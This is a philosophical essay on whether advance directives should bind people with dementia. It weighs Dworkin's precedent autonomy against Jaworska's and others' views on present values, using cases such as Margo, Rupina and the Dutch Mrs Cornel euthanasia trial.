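Dworkin also holds that something can make a person's life better in the critical sense only if she endorses its value at some level. What is good for her also depends on how it fits the life she has led. He therefore thinks people work out their critical interests by forming a view of their life as a whole, and that advanced dementia takes this ability away. Margo can still enjoy herself and feel pain, so she has experiential interests, but she can't form new critical ones.

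Margo's earlier critical interests have not lapsed, because they were about her whole life and her illness is part of it. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already distinguished between considering a demented person as he is now and considering him in light of his entire life. If Margo was convinced that years of dementia would spoil her life, each further year makes it worse by that standard, however pleasant the year is. This reasoning assumes that the woman who signed the document and the woman who is ill are the same person. Dworkin acknowledged that, according to many theories of personal identity, they are not the same person if few connections of memory and personality remain.

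### Why her earlier decision might still bind

Dworkin bases his argument about autonomy on why we should respect other people's choices, not on what is good for Margo. The reason can't only be that people may know their own interests best, because we let adults smoke even when they admit that it is bad for them. He answers that autonomy lets people live according to their own characters and convictions. The right to autonomy therefore protects a capacity, which he defines as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

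Someone whose wishes contradict each other from hour to hour, and who shows no steady aims, lacks this capacity. Doing what she asks may be kind, but it doesn't respect her autonomy. The decisions she made while she had the capacity remain in force, because she never cancelled them with another autonomous decision. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. Margo's pleasure in her life can't revoke the document, because pleasure isn't a decision. Dworkin accepted that people might treat her because they found it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he thought this would violate her autonomy.

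### How valuing differs from wanting

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of this reasoning but challenges one premise in each argument. She denies that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Both replies rest on the claim that people can value things without having any view of their lives as a whole.

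She distinguishes valuing from mere desiring by how people regard their own attitude. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she writes that people hold their values to be "correct, or at least correct for us" and think it would be a mistake to lose them. A smoker does not think this about his craving. People can also typically give a reason for a value, usually by relating it to other things they think good, and they accept that someone could criticise it and they might have to revise it. Their values also affect their self-respect, so they tend to be proud when they live up to them and ashamed when they fall short.

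None of these marks requires a view of one's whole life. Imagine a retired nurse in the middle stage of Alzheimer's who insists on serving the tea at her day centre. When someone asks why, she says that people ought to look after each other. If a man explains that he likes to pour his own, she agrees to leave him the pot. She is ashamed when she finds that she has missed someone, and the thought that she might one day stop caring about the others shocks her. She could do all this without remembering that she was a nurse or knowing what she will be doing next year.

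Dworkin could reply that helping with the tea is not a critical interest, because the nurse has no view about how it contributes to her life. He can define the term that way, but then it is less clear why critical interests should matter more than other interests. They seemed to matter more than enjoyment because people think they would be mistaken not to recognise them, and the nurse thinks the same about helping others.

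Franklin-Hall agrees with Jaworska that a value can be local and still help to define what is good for a person. When people have both local and global values, he usually gives more weight to the global ones, because they tend to be what someone has concluded after trying to put everything in proportion. But a person may have thought much less about his notions of the good life than about his everyday commitments, and then the commitments should count for more. This seems right. If global values get their extra weight from the thought behind them, losing them does not make a patient's remaining values count for less.

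Margo is a harder case. Firlik describes her pleasures, but someone can enjoy mysteries and music without valuing them, and he gives little sign of what Margo would be ashamed to neglect. Jaworska shows that someone who can no longer see her life as a whole can still have values, but one would have to spend time with Margo to know whether she had any.

### Jaworska's patients

Jaworska's paper opens with Mrs Rogoff, a woman in her eighties who had run a liquor business, liked living alone and guarded her privacy. Before a risky operation she signed a living will, asking doctors not to prolong her life if she became a burden to her family or could no longer enjoy the life she had. She then developed dementia. A live-in housekeeper now looks after her much as one would a child, and Mrs Rogoff enjoys her company. She also enjoys visits from her grandchildren and tells them muddled stories that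 mix her past with television episodes. In her clearer moments she tells them that she is scared to die.

Jaworska's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar change in a woman who once valued independence above all else. She has lost that commitment but still values her ties to her family, which gives her a strong interest in staying alive. This is a plausible interpretation of Mrs Rogoff too. Her fear of death is weak evidence for it, because someone who values nothing can still be afraid to die. Her pleasure in her grandchildren is better evidence, though it is stronger evidence that she cares about them than that she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring.

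Mr O'Connor changed in the opposite direction. He had been a deeply religious man who thought it completely unacceptable to take his own life or withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's undermined his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs gradually faded. His wife has died, and in his grief he says he is ready to die. He seems to have lost his faith but kept his devotion to his wife. He still understands that she is gone, and his remark sounds like a judgement about whether his life is worth prolonging without her. A doctor should first ask whether he is depressed, since depressed people say similar things with or without dementia. If he isn't, giving authority to his present values would favour letting him die, so Jaworska's view does not always favour keeping patients alive.

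Her clearest example of valuing comes from a study by the psychologist Steven Sabat. Hirsch (2023) adapts it in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* into the story of Martha, who is 75 and has had Alzheimer's for five years. Martha can't name the day of the week, the month or the year, and she gets lost more and more often in the day centre she has attended for two years. She regularly takes part in research on Alzheimer's. When someone asks her about it, she says that of course she could have refused, but "if I can help myself and others, I will". In Hirsch's version, she seems particularly satisfied after a session and becomes aggressive when staff won't let her take part.

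Martha's reason for what she does is that it helps people. She also knows she had a choice. Her satisfaction afterwards may be something like pride, though it could just be enjoyment of the attention. Nothing she says depends on what kind of life she has led or on how the research fits into it.

### Isolated cases and old habits

A few articulate patients may prove little about dementia in general, but if Dworkin is claiming that nobody can have values after losing a sense of her life as a whole, one clear counterexample refutes him. The patient must have lost that sense, though, and not knowing what year it is doesn't show that she has. Dworkin could say that Martha still has some idea of her life, and that he was writing about people whose dementia is more advanced. Jaworska can answer that even if Martha has such an idea, her reason for volunteering doesn't rely on it, so there is no reason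 to expect the value to disappear when the idea does.

We can't tell from these cases how many patients still have values. According to Hirsch, Jaworska acknowledged in her 2007 paper that nobody had yet systematically documented this kind of attitude in Alzheimer's patients, and she relied on individual cases. The patients she describes may also be unusual, because they could explain themselves to an interviewer. A patient who has lost most of her words might value things just as much but be unable to say so. Carers therefore have to judge each patient individually. Hirsch points out that this takes long acquaintance, which care staff are more likely to have than doctors.

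Another doubt is that remarks like Martha's may be habit. Polite people say that they are glad to help, and someone might go on saying it long after she has stopped meaning anything by it. Franklin-Hall raises the related possibility that a person with dementia could hold on to a conviction rigidly after losing the ability to reflect on the grounds for it, and so be unable to adapt it to new circumstances. He suggests that her present conviction may deserve less weight if she would have applied it differently when she was well.

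A stock phrase would not explain why Martha gets angry when staff turn her away. Many healthy people also learned their values as children and defend them in their parents' words, and we don't conclude that these values are not really theirs. On the 1999 account, though, a value has to be open to revision, and Martha's may not be. Staff could tell her that a particular study had turned out to be no use to anyone. If she lost interest in it, she had probably wanted to go because she wanted to help. If she still insisted on going, she might mainly like the outing.

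It can be hard to tell which of a patient's wishes express her values, even when she talks freely. In *Memory, identity and dementia*, Walker and McMillan (2017) use Christine Korsgaard's account of personal identity to argue that Dworkin and Jaworska are both partly right. They add that judging whether a decision fits a person's identity may be harder than either Dworkin or Jaworska suggests.

### Losing memory before losing values

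Jaworska also draws on neuroscience to argue that valuing can outlast memory. Vegetarian for Life's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024), an article based on an interview with the ethicist Andrea Lavazza, summarizes Jaworska's reasoning. Early on, Alzheimer's damages the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, so patients tend to lose recent memories before older ones. Other parts of the brain keep working for longer, and emotional bonds can stay strong. A woman who can't remember last month will have trouble seeing her life as a continuing story, but she may still think some things are important.

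An experiment by Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio (1997), which Franklin-Hall and Jaworska describe, shows how far likes and dislikes can survive without memory. The patient had extensive brain damage that included the hippocampal region and could not retain new information for longer than about forty seconds. Over five days, he dealt with three staff members he had not met before. One was friendly and granted him small favours, another was unpleasant and gave him tedious tests, and the third was businesslike. Afterwards he recognised none of them. The researchers then showed him photographs that paired each of them with a stranger and asked whom he would go to for a treat. He chose the friendly one 88% of the time, the businesslike one 56% and the unpleasant one 22%. Guessing would have produced about 50% for each.

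The experiment supports Jaworska's claim that emotional learning doesn't need conscious memory. It gives less support to the claim that valuing survives, because a person can choose a friendly face without thinking the choice is correct or feeling ashamed of choosing badly. Alzheimer's also spreads well beyond the hippocampus, at different speeds in different people, so Mrs Rogoff's daughter can't work out how much her mother still values from the fact that memory usually goes first. But given that fact, she would be wrong to infer from her mother's muddled stories alone that nothing matters to her mother any more.

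### Holding a value and acting on it

As Jaworska explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's definition of the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to hold genuine values or convictions with the ability to enact them in the complicated circumstances of the real world. Most healthy adults have both, so it rarely matters which of them we are respecting. But a patient in the middle stage of Alzheimer's may have the first ability without the second. For example, she may be convinced that helping others is good, but have such poor short-term memory that she is constantly confused about how to do it.

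Dworkin holds that this patient has lost her autonomy because she can't run her life by her own standards, so her earlier wishes take priority. Jaworska argues that holding values matters most, because autonomous decisions start from values. On Jaworska's view, as long as a patient can value things, interests based on her present values have authority over how others treat her. The surrogate who decides on her behalf can set aside conflicting interests from her past, and should help her act on what she values.

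A surrogate can help a patient act on her values, but he can't supply them for her. Martha can't register for a study or get there on time, but someone at the day centre can fill in the form and drive her, and the purpose of the trip is still hers. If she had no values left and the same person decided that research was a worthwhile way for her to spend her mornings, the purpose would be his. Competent people also rely on others to carry out their aims. A man who wants his money to go to his niece may understand almost nothing about trusts, but a solicitor who sets one up for him is still carrying out his wishes.

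Jaworska writes that the capacity to value makes possible only "the most minimal and basic level of autonomy", and that people need other capacities to develop it further. Waissbluth, who quotes her in *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease*, thinks that people with Alzheimer's exercise this minimal autonomy through someone else's agency, and that they need more help with it as the disease advances.

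It also doesn't follow that a patient should get whatever she asks for. The encyclopedia entry says that someone who has never been competent may value something without realising that it would be terribly destructive to her other values, and that whoever decides for her should then protect those other values. The same must be true of many people with dementia. If a drug trial would leave Martha too exhausted to enjoy her family's visits, and she values the visits more, a surrogate could refuse it for the sake of her own values.

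Jaworska thinks others should treat a patient who can still value like "any other person whose values and commitments change over time". Waissbluth also attributes to her the view that Alzheimer's brings a new person into existence, but her comparison suggests the opposite, since it describes one person who changes. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objects instead that such a patient did not change her mind; "the disease changed her mind". His objection is a serious reason to think that Mr O'Connor's lost faith might still count for something, but not a reason to doubt that his devotion to his wife is a value he holds now.

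### From valuing to caring

In her 1999 paper, Jaworska held that valuing something involves judging it good or right, at least for oneself. By 2007, she no longer required this judgment and held that a lasting pattern of emotion and attention is enough, even if the person has no opinion about whether that pattern is correct. Franklin-Hall notes that this change also lowers the threshold for authority. On the later view, a patient's present outlook has authority as long as she can care about something, and others should consult her former values only when she has lost that ability too.

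The 2007 version covers more people, including a patient who lights up when her grandson arrives and frets when he is late, but who can't say what is good about having him there. It also covers the four-year-old who brings her brother a blanket, though she might fail the 1999 test because she has no idea that her concern for him could be correct or mistaken. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska describe the ability to think of something as appropriate, and the ability to reflect on one's own attitudes, as "rather demanding cognitive achievements". If dementia damages these abilities before it damages the emotions, some patients who have stopped valuing in the 1999 sense will go on caring for a time.

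The change also affects the argument with Frankfurt. Someone who thinks it would be a mistake to lose a value is taking a view of her own attitude, which is close to endorsing it on reflection. A patient who meets the 1999 standard may therefore be a counterexample to Dworkin but not to Frankfurt, who could say that the patient still has the higher-order attitudes his theory requires. Even if Jaworska was right in 1999 about every patient she described, she still needs the later account of caring to show that an attitude can be someone's own without endorsement.

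However, dropping the evaluation weakens Jaworska's reply to Dworkin. The nurse's wish to help seemed to be a critical interest because she thought it would be a mistake to lose it. A patient who only cares has no such thought, so Dworkin could classify her caring as a complicated experiential interest. Jaworska's best answer is that people who care are concerned about something other than how their own lives feel. A grandmother who cares about her grandson wants him to get home safely even if she will have forgotten the journey by the time he arrives. Her wish isn't an interest in pleasant experience, although it isn't a conviction about the good life either.

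Franklin-Hall prefers to give judgement a special role. In his view, concerns can have authority without reflection, but a person's values can overrule them, and a concern that she consciously disavows has no authority. He gives the example of social rules that someone no longer believes in but can't shake off emotionally. Jaworska disagrees, because she thinks that a person's cares are her own even when she repudiates them. The disagreement matters less for patients who can no longer make such judgements, because nothing in their present outlook could overrule what they care about.

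### Values that someone else must carry out

Hirsch thinks other people have a duty to help Martha act on what she cares about, because her caring still expresses the identification that autonomy involves. She is replying to a version of the objection that Martha's wish to help, even if it is her own, carries little authority because she can do so little about it. Hirsch takes the term "marginal agents" from Jaworska and applies it to young children, people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's and sometimes people with mental illnesses such as addiction. She contrasts Martha with Helen, a 46-year-old who refuses further chemotherapy after discussing it with her husband and her psychotherapist. Helen's autonomy gives her a right to refuse, whereas Martha can't understand and assess medical information well enough for a right of informed consent to be any use to her.

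Hirsch bases this duty on the claim that autonomy is valuable for its own sake. She cites a thought experiment by Steven Wall, in which a well-meaning adviser knows all your talents and desires and offers to run your life. Wall thinks most people would refuse. Hirsch infers that if autonomy is valuable in this way, it is valuable even in people who need help to exercise it.

The thought experiment does not support that inference very well. People who turn the adviser down want to run their own lives, which Martha has largely lost the ability to do. If anything, their refusal suggests that acting on one's values is a large part of what makes autonomy worth having. A better reply compares Martha with people whose disabilities are physical. A woman paralysed by a stroke may need help with everything she wants to do, but we don't give her values less weight for that reason. She can tell her helpers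 exactly what she wants, whereas Martha can do so only in part and may be misunderstood. Martha's helpers therefore have a reason to be careful about what they conclude from her remarks and moods, but this does not make what she values any less important.

Hirsch appeals to Martha's autonomy, and not just to her strong interests, because she thinks the word "interests" suggests general goods, such as freedom from pain, and hides what is distinctive about caring. She also thinks that speaking only of interests makes it too easy to overrule a patient for her own good. In their standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress do not extend obligations to respect autonomy to people who can't act autonomously enough. On that view, staff who stopped Martha from volunteering would owe her an explanation only in terms of her welfare.

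Fulfilling the duty could require someone to do nearly all the work of getting Martha into a study, and finding out whether she really wants to join could take a long time. Hirsch mentions a programme at the University Hospital in Geneva that uses comics to explain medical terms and procedures to adults with intellectual disabilities, autism or multiple disabilities. She argues that hospitals already make great efforts for patients' well-being and could justify comparable efforts for their autonomy. She also takes seriously the philosopher Marina Oshana's warning that people who value autonomy too highly may push patients to direct their own lives more than they can manage. On days when Martha's health is very poor, her carers might reasonably keep her at the centre even though she wants to go.

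## When present cares conflict with former values

Staff who help Martha get to a research session are helping her do something she cares about, and nothing in her story suggests that she would have objected when she was well. The choice is harder when a patient's present cares conflict with the values she held for most of her life. People often try to settle such questions beforehand with an advance directive, which gives instructions for their care in case they lose capacity. A doctor writing in the NZ Herald's *Then v now* reports that almost half of the roughly 600 ethics consultations in a year at one hospital system dealt with disagreements over these documents.

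### Rupina's pneumonia

In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Jennifer Hawkins imagines a woman called Rupina, whose directive refused treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's. Rupina knew that the disease advances slowly, so her directive might shorten her life by years, and that some patients are happy. She refused treatment because she didn't like the thought of her life ending in a demented phase, not to avoid a vegetative state or months of terror. Now she is in the middle stage of Alzheimer's and content most of the time. She still cares about many things, and she has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it.

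These details make Rupina's case easier to judge than Margo's. But Hawkins warns that Rupina is not typical, because many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious.

If Jaworska is right, Rupina's present cares are truly her own. Her earlier dislike of a demented ending was also her own, and since she had thought about it carefully, it would probably have passed Frankfurt's test too. We can use a theory of internality to show that both attitudes belong to her, but not to decide which should prevail or whether an attitude she has lost still counts. Hawkins points out that Jaworska's reply to Dworkin replaces a conflict between a value and a pleasure with a conflict between two values. Someone could still argue that the older value should prevail.

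What is good for Rupina may also differ from what respect for her requires, as it does for adults who smoke. Hawkins writes only about Rupina's good and takes no position on whether her directive binds her doctors anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual legal view puts respect first. Doctors should follow a directive if there is one. Otherwise they should work out what the patient would have decided, and consider what is best for her only if they can't do that. The law first developed these rules for patients who had permanently lost consciousness and so had no present wishes to conflict with their old ones.

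The table applies eight views to Rupina. Only Hawkins discusses her by name. Carter writes about Margo in *Advance Directives* (2022), and Franklin-Hall sets end-of-life decisions aside, so his entry extends his view.

| View | What it implies for Rupina | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold antibiotics, both for her good and out of respect | She never gave up her old convictions while competent, so they still define her most important interests |
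| Dresser | Treat her | Decisions affect only the present and future, and her interests depend on what she can still take an interest in |
| Shiffrin | Treat her if that is what she chooses | Controlling one's own experience by choosing deserves protection, even without settled values |
| McMahan | Treat her for her present good, but withhold treatment overall | Her ties to her earlier self are weak, but that self lived the longer, more unified and autonomous part of her life |
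| Jaworska | Treat her | She can still value things, so her present values have authority |
| Hawkins | Treat her, if only her good is in question | Nothing is good for her at a time when she could not respond to it positively |
| Franklin-Hall | Her old value still counts, alongside what she cares about now | She can't have revised a value that she is no longer able to reflect on |
| Carter | Treat her | If she could reflect, but still had dementia, she would not reject her wish to live |

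### What is good for her now

Dworkin's reason for letting Margo die, that years of dementia can spoil a whole life, applies to Rupina too. In a passage Hawkins quotes, Dworkin compares this concern to how we "might worry about the effect of a play's last scene". He thinks it doesn't matter that a person with dementia can no longer appreciate being spared the ending she wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with a sailor who cares about his beautiful wooden boat. It makes sense for someone to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies.

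Hawkins tests this way of thinking on Fariya, who spends years writing poems and wants above all to publish them. She then decides to become a literary critic, in a world where critics don't take published poets seriously. A friend who now got her poems published would harm her, however much she once wanted it. Dworkin can accept this because Fariya chose to give up her ambition. But Rupina gradually forgot her wish for a life without dementia and never rejected it, so Hawkins needs a different argument.

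Under Hawkins's nonalienness principle, something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. A positive response can be a feeling or a judgement. Hawkins wants a person's good to be able to engage her as she is, so how she would respond if she were cleverer or better informed in other ways is irrelevant. A child who hates broccoli may still have a good reason to eat it. Although it isn't good for her in itself, it helps keep her healthy enough to play football, which she enjoys.

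Hawkins argues that many theories of well-being already respect this principle. Philosophers gave up the simple view that getting what you want is always good for you, partly because people sometimes get what they want and find no value in it. One of their examples is Beth, a happy accountant who longs to be a writer but discovers that the life doesn't suit her when she tries it. If Beth's unfulfilling success is not good for her, it is hard to see how an early death could be good for Rupina. Rupina would still be frightened even if someone explained that dying now would give her life the shape she once wanted.

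A follower of Dworkin could say that the shape of a life is good for a person without being good for her at any particular time. Hawkins finds such timeless goods very odd and would accept them only as a last resort. Some philosophers have used them to explain why death is bad for someone who no longer exists, but she sees no similar need for them when events happen during a life. Her judgment may be too quick, because the shape of a life belongs to the whole life and is therefore the best candidate for a timeless good. Still, Hawkins shows that Dworkin needs such a good, and his comparison of a life to a play doesn't establish that any exist.

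Hawkins's principle is harder to accept in Franklin-Hall's case of Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's and lives fairly contentedly in a care home, where he walks around the common areas half undressed. The administrators don't worry about this because he doesn't seem to mind. His children are troubled by it because he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to living with dignity. If Mr Amato would be indifferent to getting his privacy back, the principle implies that privacy is no longer good for him in itself. Yet many people would think the home was failing him. Hawkins can reply that the home may be failing to respect him without making him worse off. This is a good reply, but it also means that Rupina's doctors could have had a duty to follow the directive even if Hawkins is right about what was good for Rupina.

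Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who began criticising the use of past wishes in the 1980s, is more blunt. In a 1986 article that Franklin-Hall quotes, she calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. She also argues that whoever decides for a patient is managing the patient's life from now on. In her view, it may be sad that some of the patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them.

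Dworkin answers that some past interests can still be satisfied. Buying dolls for a grown woman because she liked them at six would be pointless, but someone can still look after the sailor's boat. This defeats the argument from the direction of time, since a decision about the future can serve an interest from the past. That leaves Dresser with her other claim, that people have an interest only in what they can still take an interest in. This claim is close to Hawkins's principle, and Mr Amato's case is equally a problem for both.

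### Two stages of one life

Dresser also considers a possibility that Dworkin acknowledged, that someone with severe dementia is literally no longer the same individual. Rupina's directive would then be one woman's instruction to let another woman die. Hawkins assumes that Rupina is the same person throughout, which seems right for someone in the middle stage who still holds some of her old values. Her directive might have authority even if she were not. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock have argued that people have something like a property right over what becomes of them after they stop being persons, much as they do over their corpses, though the comparison is not very convincing when the successor is awake and afraid.

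In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan accepts that the healthy woman and the ill one are the same individual, but doubts that either has much reason to be concerned about the other. Most people have a special concern for their own future. A man who is having a tooth out next week dreads it in a way he wouldn't dread a stranger's extraction. McMahan thinks this concern should be weaker when the psychological connections over time, and the brain connections that underlie them, are weaker. On this view, the healthy Rupina had only a slight reason of this kind to worry about her demented years, and Rupina now has only a slight reason to care about her earlier plans.

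Hawkins notes that this by itself favours antibiotics, because Rupina's strongest interests are now in her present and near future. McMahan nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion. He gives priority to the interests of the earlier self, which he calls the "higher self", because they belong to the longer and more unified part of her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live.

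If this is a conflict between two selves, it's strange that the past one should win. Hawkins imagines a charity worker with money to help one of two strangers, who would gain equally and have no prior claim to it. If one of them turns out to be dead, his claim seems much weaker than the living stranger's, even if the dead have interests. McMahan's defenders can answer that the benefit doesn't go to a past self, because Rupina is one woman with one life, and dying now would make that life better. But this is Dworkin's argument again, and it depends on a good that Rupina can't respond to.

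In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska objects that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient now stands to lose her life. Jaworska would therefore give priority to the present patient's survival even if the patient no longer counted as a person. This is persuasive in Rupina's case because she expected to dislike a demented ending but did not think it would make the rest of her life worthless. It would be less persuasive for someone who had organised their whole life around avoiding such an ending.

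### What respect requires

In his 1986 paper, Dworkin defends precedent autonomy with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man later needs blood and begs for it in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Suppose instead that he begs for blood while deranged by an accident, and that he will recover and be appalled. Dworkin says that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, because while deranged he lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. Dworkin would say the same of Rupina.

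Unlike Rupina, the Witness will recover. Dworkin anticipates this objection and replies that the man's future regret can't be what matters, because doctors should ignore it if he pleads for the transfusion while in his right mind. This shows that future regret isn't enough to override a plea, but not that incapacity is enough without regret, since the man will regret the transfusion in both versions. Testing that would require a patient who has permanently lost capacity and will never regret being treated. Rupina is such a patient, and people disagree about her case.

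Seana Shiffrin questions whether respect for autonomy depends on such a demanding capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her 2004 reply to Dworkin holds that an important part of autonomy is being able to control one's experience by choosing. A patient who picks the garden over the television exercises this control, even if her choice reflects no lasting value. If Rupina can say that she wants the medicine, doctors have a reason to give it to her, whether or not she still has a view of her life.

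Dworkin's defenders can grant that such choices matter and still insist that acting on one's values matters in a different and more important way. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* adds that respect for autonomy doesn't require honouring desires that a person does not hold competently, which usually include desires based on a poor understanding of the facts. Rupina may not know what pneumonia is. A defender of Shiffrin could reply that Rupina needs little medical knowledge to fear dying and ask for help. Shiffrin's view also explains why it would seem worse to refuse Rupina the drug than to withhold it from a patient in a coma. But if Rupina dislikes needles and pushes the nurse away, respect for her will also gives the nurse a reason to stop, even though she wants to live.

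Jaworska's threshold favours treating Rupina, because she needs to be alive to see her grandchildren grow up, or even to keep looking after her plants. Franklin-Hall finds it puzzling that, on this view, former values carry no weight while a patient can still value something, then suddenly matter when she can't. If past values count, it is unclear why they don't count for healthy people or, if they don't count, why they should start to matter when someone becomes very ill.

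One could answer that whoever decides for a patient needs some guide to what matters to her, and that once she no longer values anything, her former values are the best guide left. We follow a dead man's will for a similar reason, though while he was alive and writing new wills, he had no right to have his relatives follow last year's. This explains why former values might serve as a fallback, but not why a patient should lose every claim based on them because she still cares about her plants and nothing else.

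### Giving up a value and losing it

Franklin-Hall therefore proposes the Revision Model, which considers a patient's values one at a time. For each value she has lost, he asks whether she is answerable for no longer holding it. She is answerable only if she can still understand what she used to value and why, and reflect critically on it. If she can, she has changed her mind, and the old value no longer counts. Otherwise, it remains her last authentic verdict and still bears on what is good for her, even while she cares about other things.

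In one example, Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, has begun giving family heirlooms to her neighbours and friends, and enjoys it very much. Keeping the heirlooms in the family used to mean a great deal to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. If she understands the reminder and still thinks her neighbours should have the things, she has revised her value. But she may be joking because she can't follow what her daughter means, in which case she hasn't revised it, and her daughter might hide the most important pieces and leave her mother plenty of others to give away.

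Rupina probably hasn't revised her value either. Hawkins says that she forgot it as the dementia progressed, and someone with no sense of her life as a whole would find it difficult to reconsider how that life should end. Her old objection to dementia would therefore still count in favour of withholding antibiotics, while her present cares would count in favour of giving them. Franklin-Hall's model doesn't determine which is weightier, and he avoids life-and-death cases partly because they force an either/or choice, as the decision about Rupina's antibiotics does.

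Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, quote a similar argument by the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. When Saul became Paul, his old values stopped defining his interests because he had given them up. Someone who develops dementia has not been converted to anything, and his values have "only disappeared beyond the horizon". They still determine what his life means to him, though he can no longer work it out. Den Hartogh adds that he would find the prospect of being happy watching the *Teletubbies* the worst part, not a consolation.

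Healthy people also lose values without reflecting on them. A man who went to church every week in his twenties may find at fifty that he hasn't been for years and doesn't mind, although he never decided to stop. We wouldn't say that going to church is still good for him because he never revoked the value. Franklin-Hall can reply that this man could think about his old faith if asked, so he is answerable for having let it go. This distinction seems reasonable, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that the less Rupina can understand her old value, the more securely it binds her.

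### Would she reject her wish to live?

Carter tries to replace the contest between autonomy and well-being with a single question about authenticity. This idea of authenticity comes from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. The reflection can be hypothetical. Carter takes this to mean that a patient doesn't need to be capable of it herself, and that someone else can do it for her using what they know of her behaviour and moods.

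Much depends on who is supposed to be reflecting. Before her illness, Rupina would have rejected her present wish to live, since she signed a document to that effect. Carter argues that her earlier self is the wrong person to ask, because she had not experienced dementia. Carter asks instead what the patient would think now if she could reflect but still had the disease. Margo's steady contentment suggests that she would not reject her life. Rupina's contentment and her fear of dying suggest the same about her.

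But if Rupina could reflect on her life as a whole again, what she wants might change, because she might again dislike the idea of her life ending in dementia. Carter concedes this but thinks it irrelevant, because Rupina will never regain that ability and nothing she does now suggests that the thought troubles her. Carter treats the deranged Jehovah's Witness differently because his derangement is temporary.

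So whether a wish is authentic seems to depend on whether medicine can cure the condition that produced it. If someone invented a drug that restored Rupina's memory and judgement, her wish to live could become inauthentic, though nothing about the wish had changed. Carter can reply that a cure would matter because Rupina, once cured, might feel alienated from what her doctors had done. That is a sensible reason to treat the two cases differently, but it concerns her future and doesn't show that the wish expresses who she is now. Without a cure, the imagined reflection adds little to what her carers already know from watching her.

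Carter's approach is more useful for directives that give several reasons. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation both because she didn't want to live with dementia and because it would probably hurt her without working if she was frail. She no longer seems to mind living with dementia, but she has given no sign of minding pain less. Her doctors could set aside the first reason and still follow the directive because of the second. This would require people to write down their reasons, which Carter recommends. Rupina's directive rested on only one reason, and her present life seems to contradict it.

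### Mrs Cornel

In 2016, a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia before she died, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel wrote a directive in which she asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still "passably conscious". In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right". In both versions she wrote that she definitely did not want to go into a home for people with dementia.

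Mrs Cornel went into a care home in March 2016. A former teacher, she mistook the other residents for children and got angry when they wouldn't do the tasks she gave them. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She cried often and told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes, saying that would be going too far.

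Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, and all of them agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had been met. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When Mrs Cornel half rose during the procedure, her son-in-law laid her back down, and Arends injected the rest of the drug. Arends interpreted the movement as a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

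Prosecutors charged Arends with murder. A district court acquitted her in 2019, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) found no error in that decision. It also set aside a disciplinary reprimand, as DutchNews.nl's *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports. According to the court's summary, a doctor may act on a written request from someone who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia. The request must ask for euthanasia in that situation, though doctors may use other evidence of what she intended to interpret its wording. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may not go ahead if her behaviour or remarks show that her condition is not the one she had in mind. In December 2021 the Dutch doctors' association changed its guidance to let members consider euthanasia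 in such cases, as DutchNews.nl's *Doctors’ association changes euthanasia guidelines for ‘complex cases’* (2021) reports.

Wijsbek and Nys think that Arends acted rightly, and that Mrs Cornel's former values and present interests did not conflict. She had dreaded this life, and it was as bad as she had feared. They think she included the odd clause about deeming the time right because the medical association then required patients to confirm their request, as her geriatrician had told her. They give no weight to her answers to Arends, because she didn't understand what euthanasia was and could not recognise herself in a mirror. For consistency, they also disregard her twenty daily requests to die. Their case that there was no conflict therefore depends on her evident misery. Someone who shares Shiffrin's view would still object that a frightened woman refused an offer three times, and that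 the doctor then secretly sedated her.

Rupina could not lawfully have received euthanasia on these terms, because she isn't suffering unbearably, but withholding antibiotics is a different act. Wijsbek and Nys argue that nobody has a right to be killed, so doctors may decline to kill a contented patient whatever she once wrote, but that it always violates a patient's autonomy to treat her against her will. This doesn't help much with Rupina, because her doctors would go against her written wishes if they treated her and against her present wishes if they didn't.

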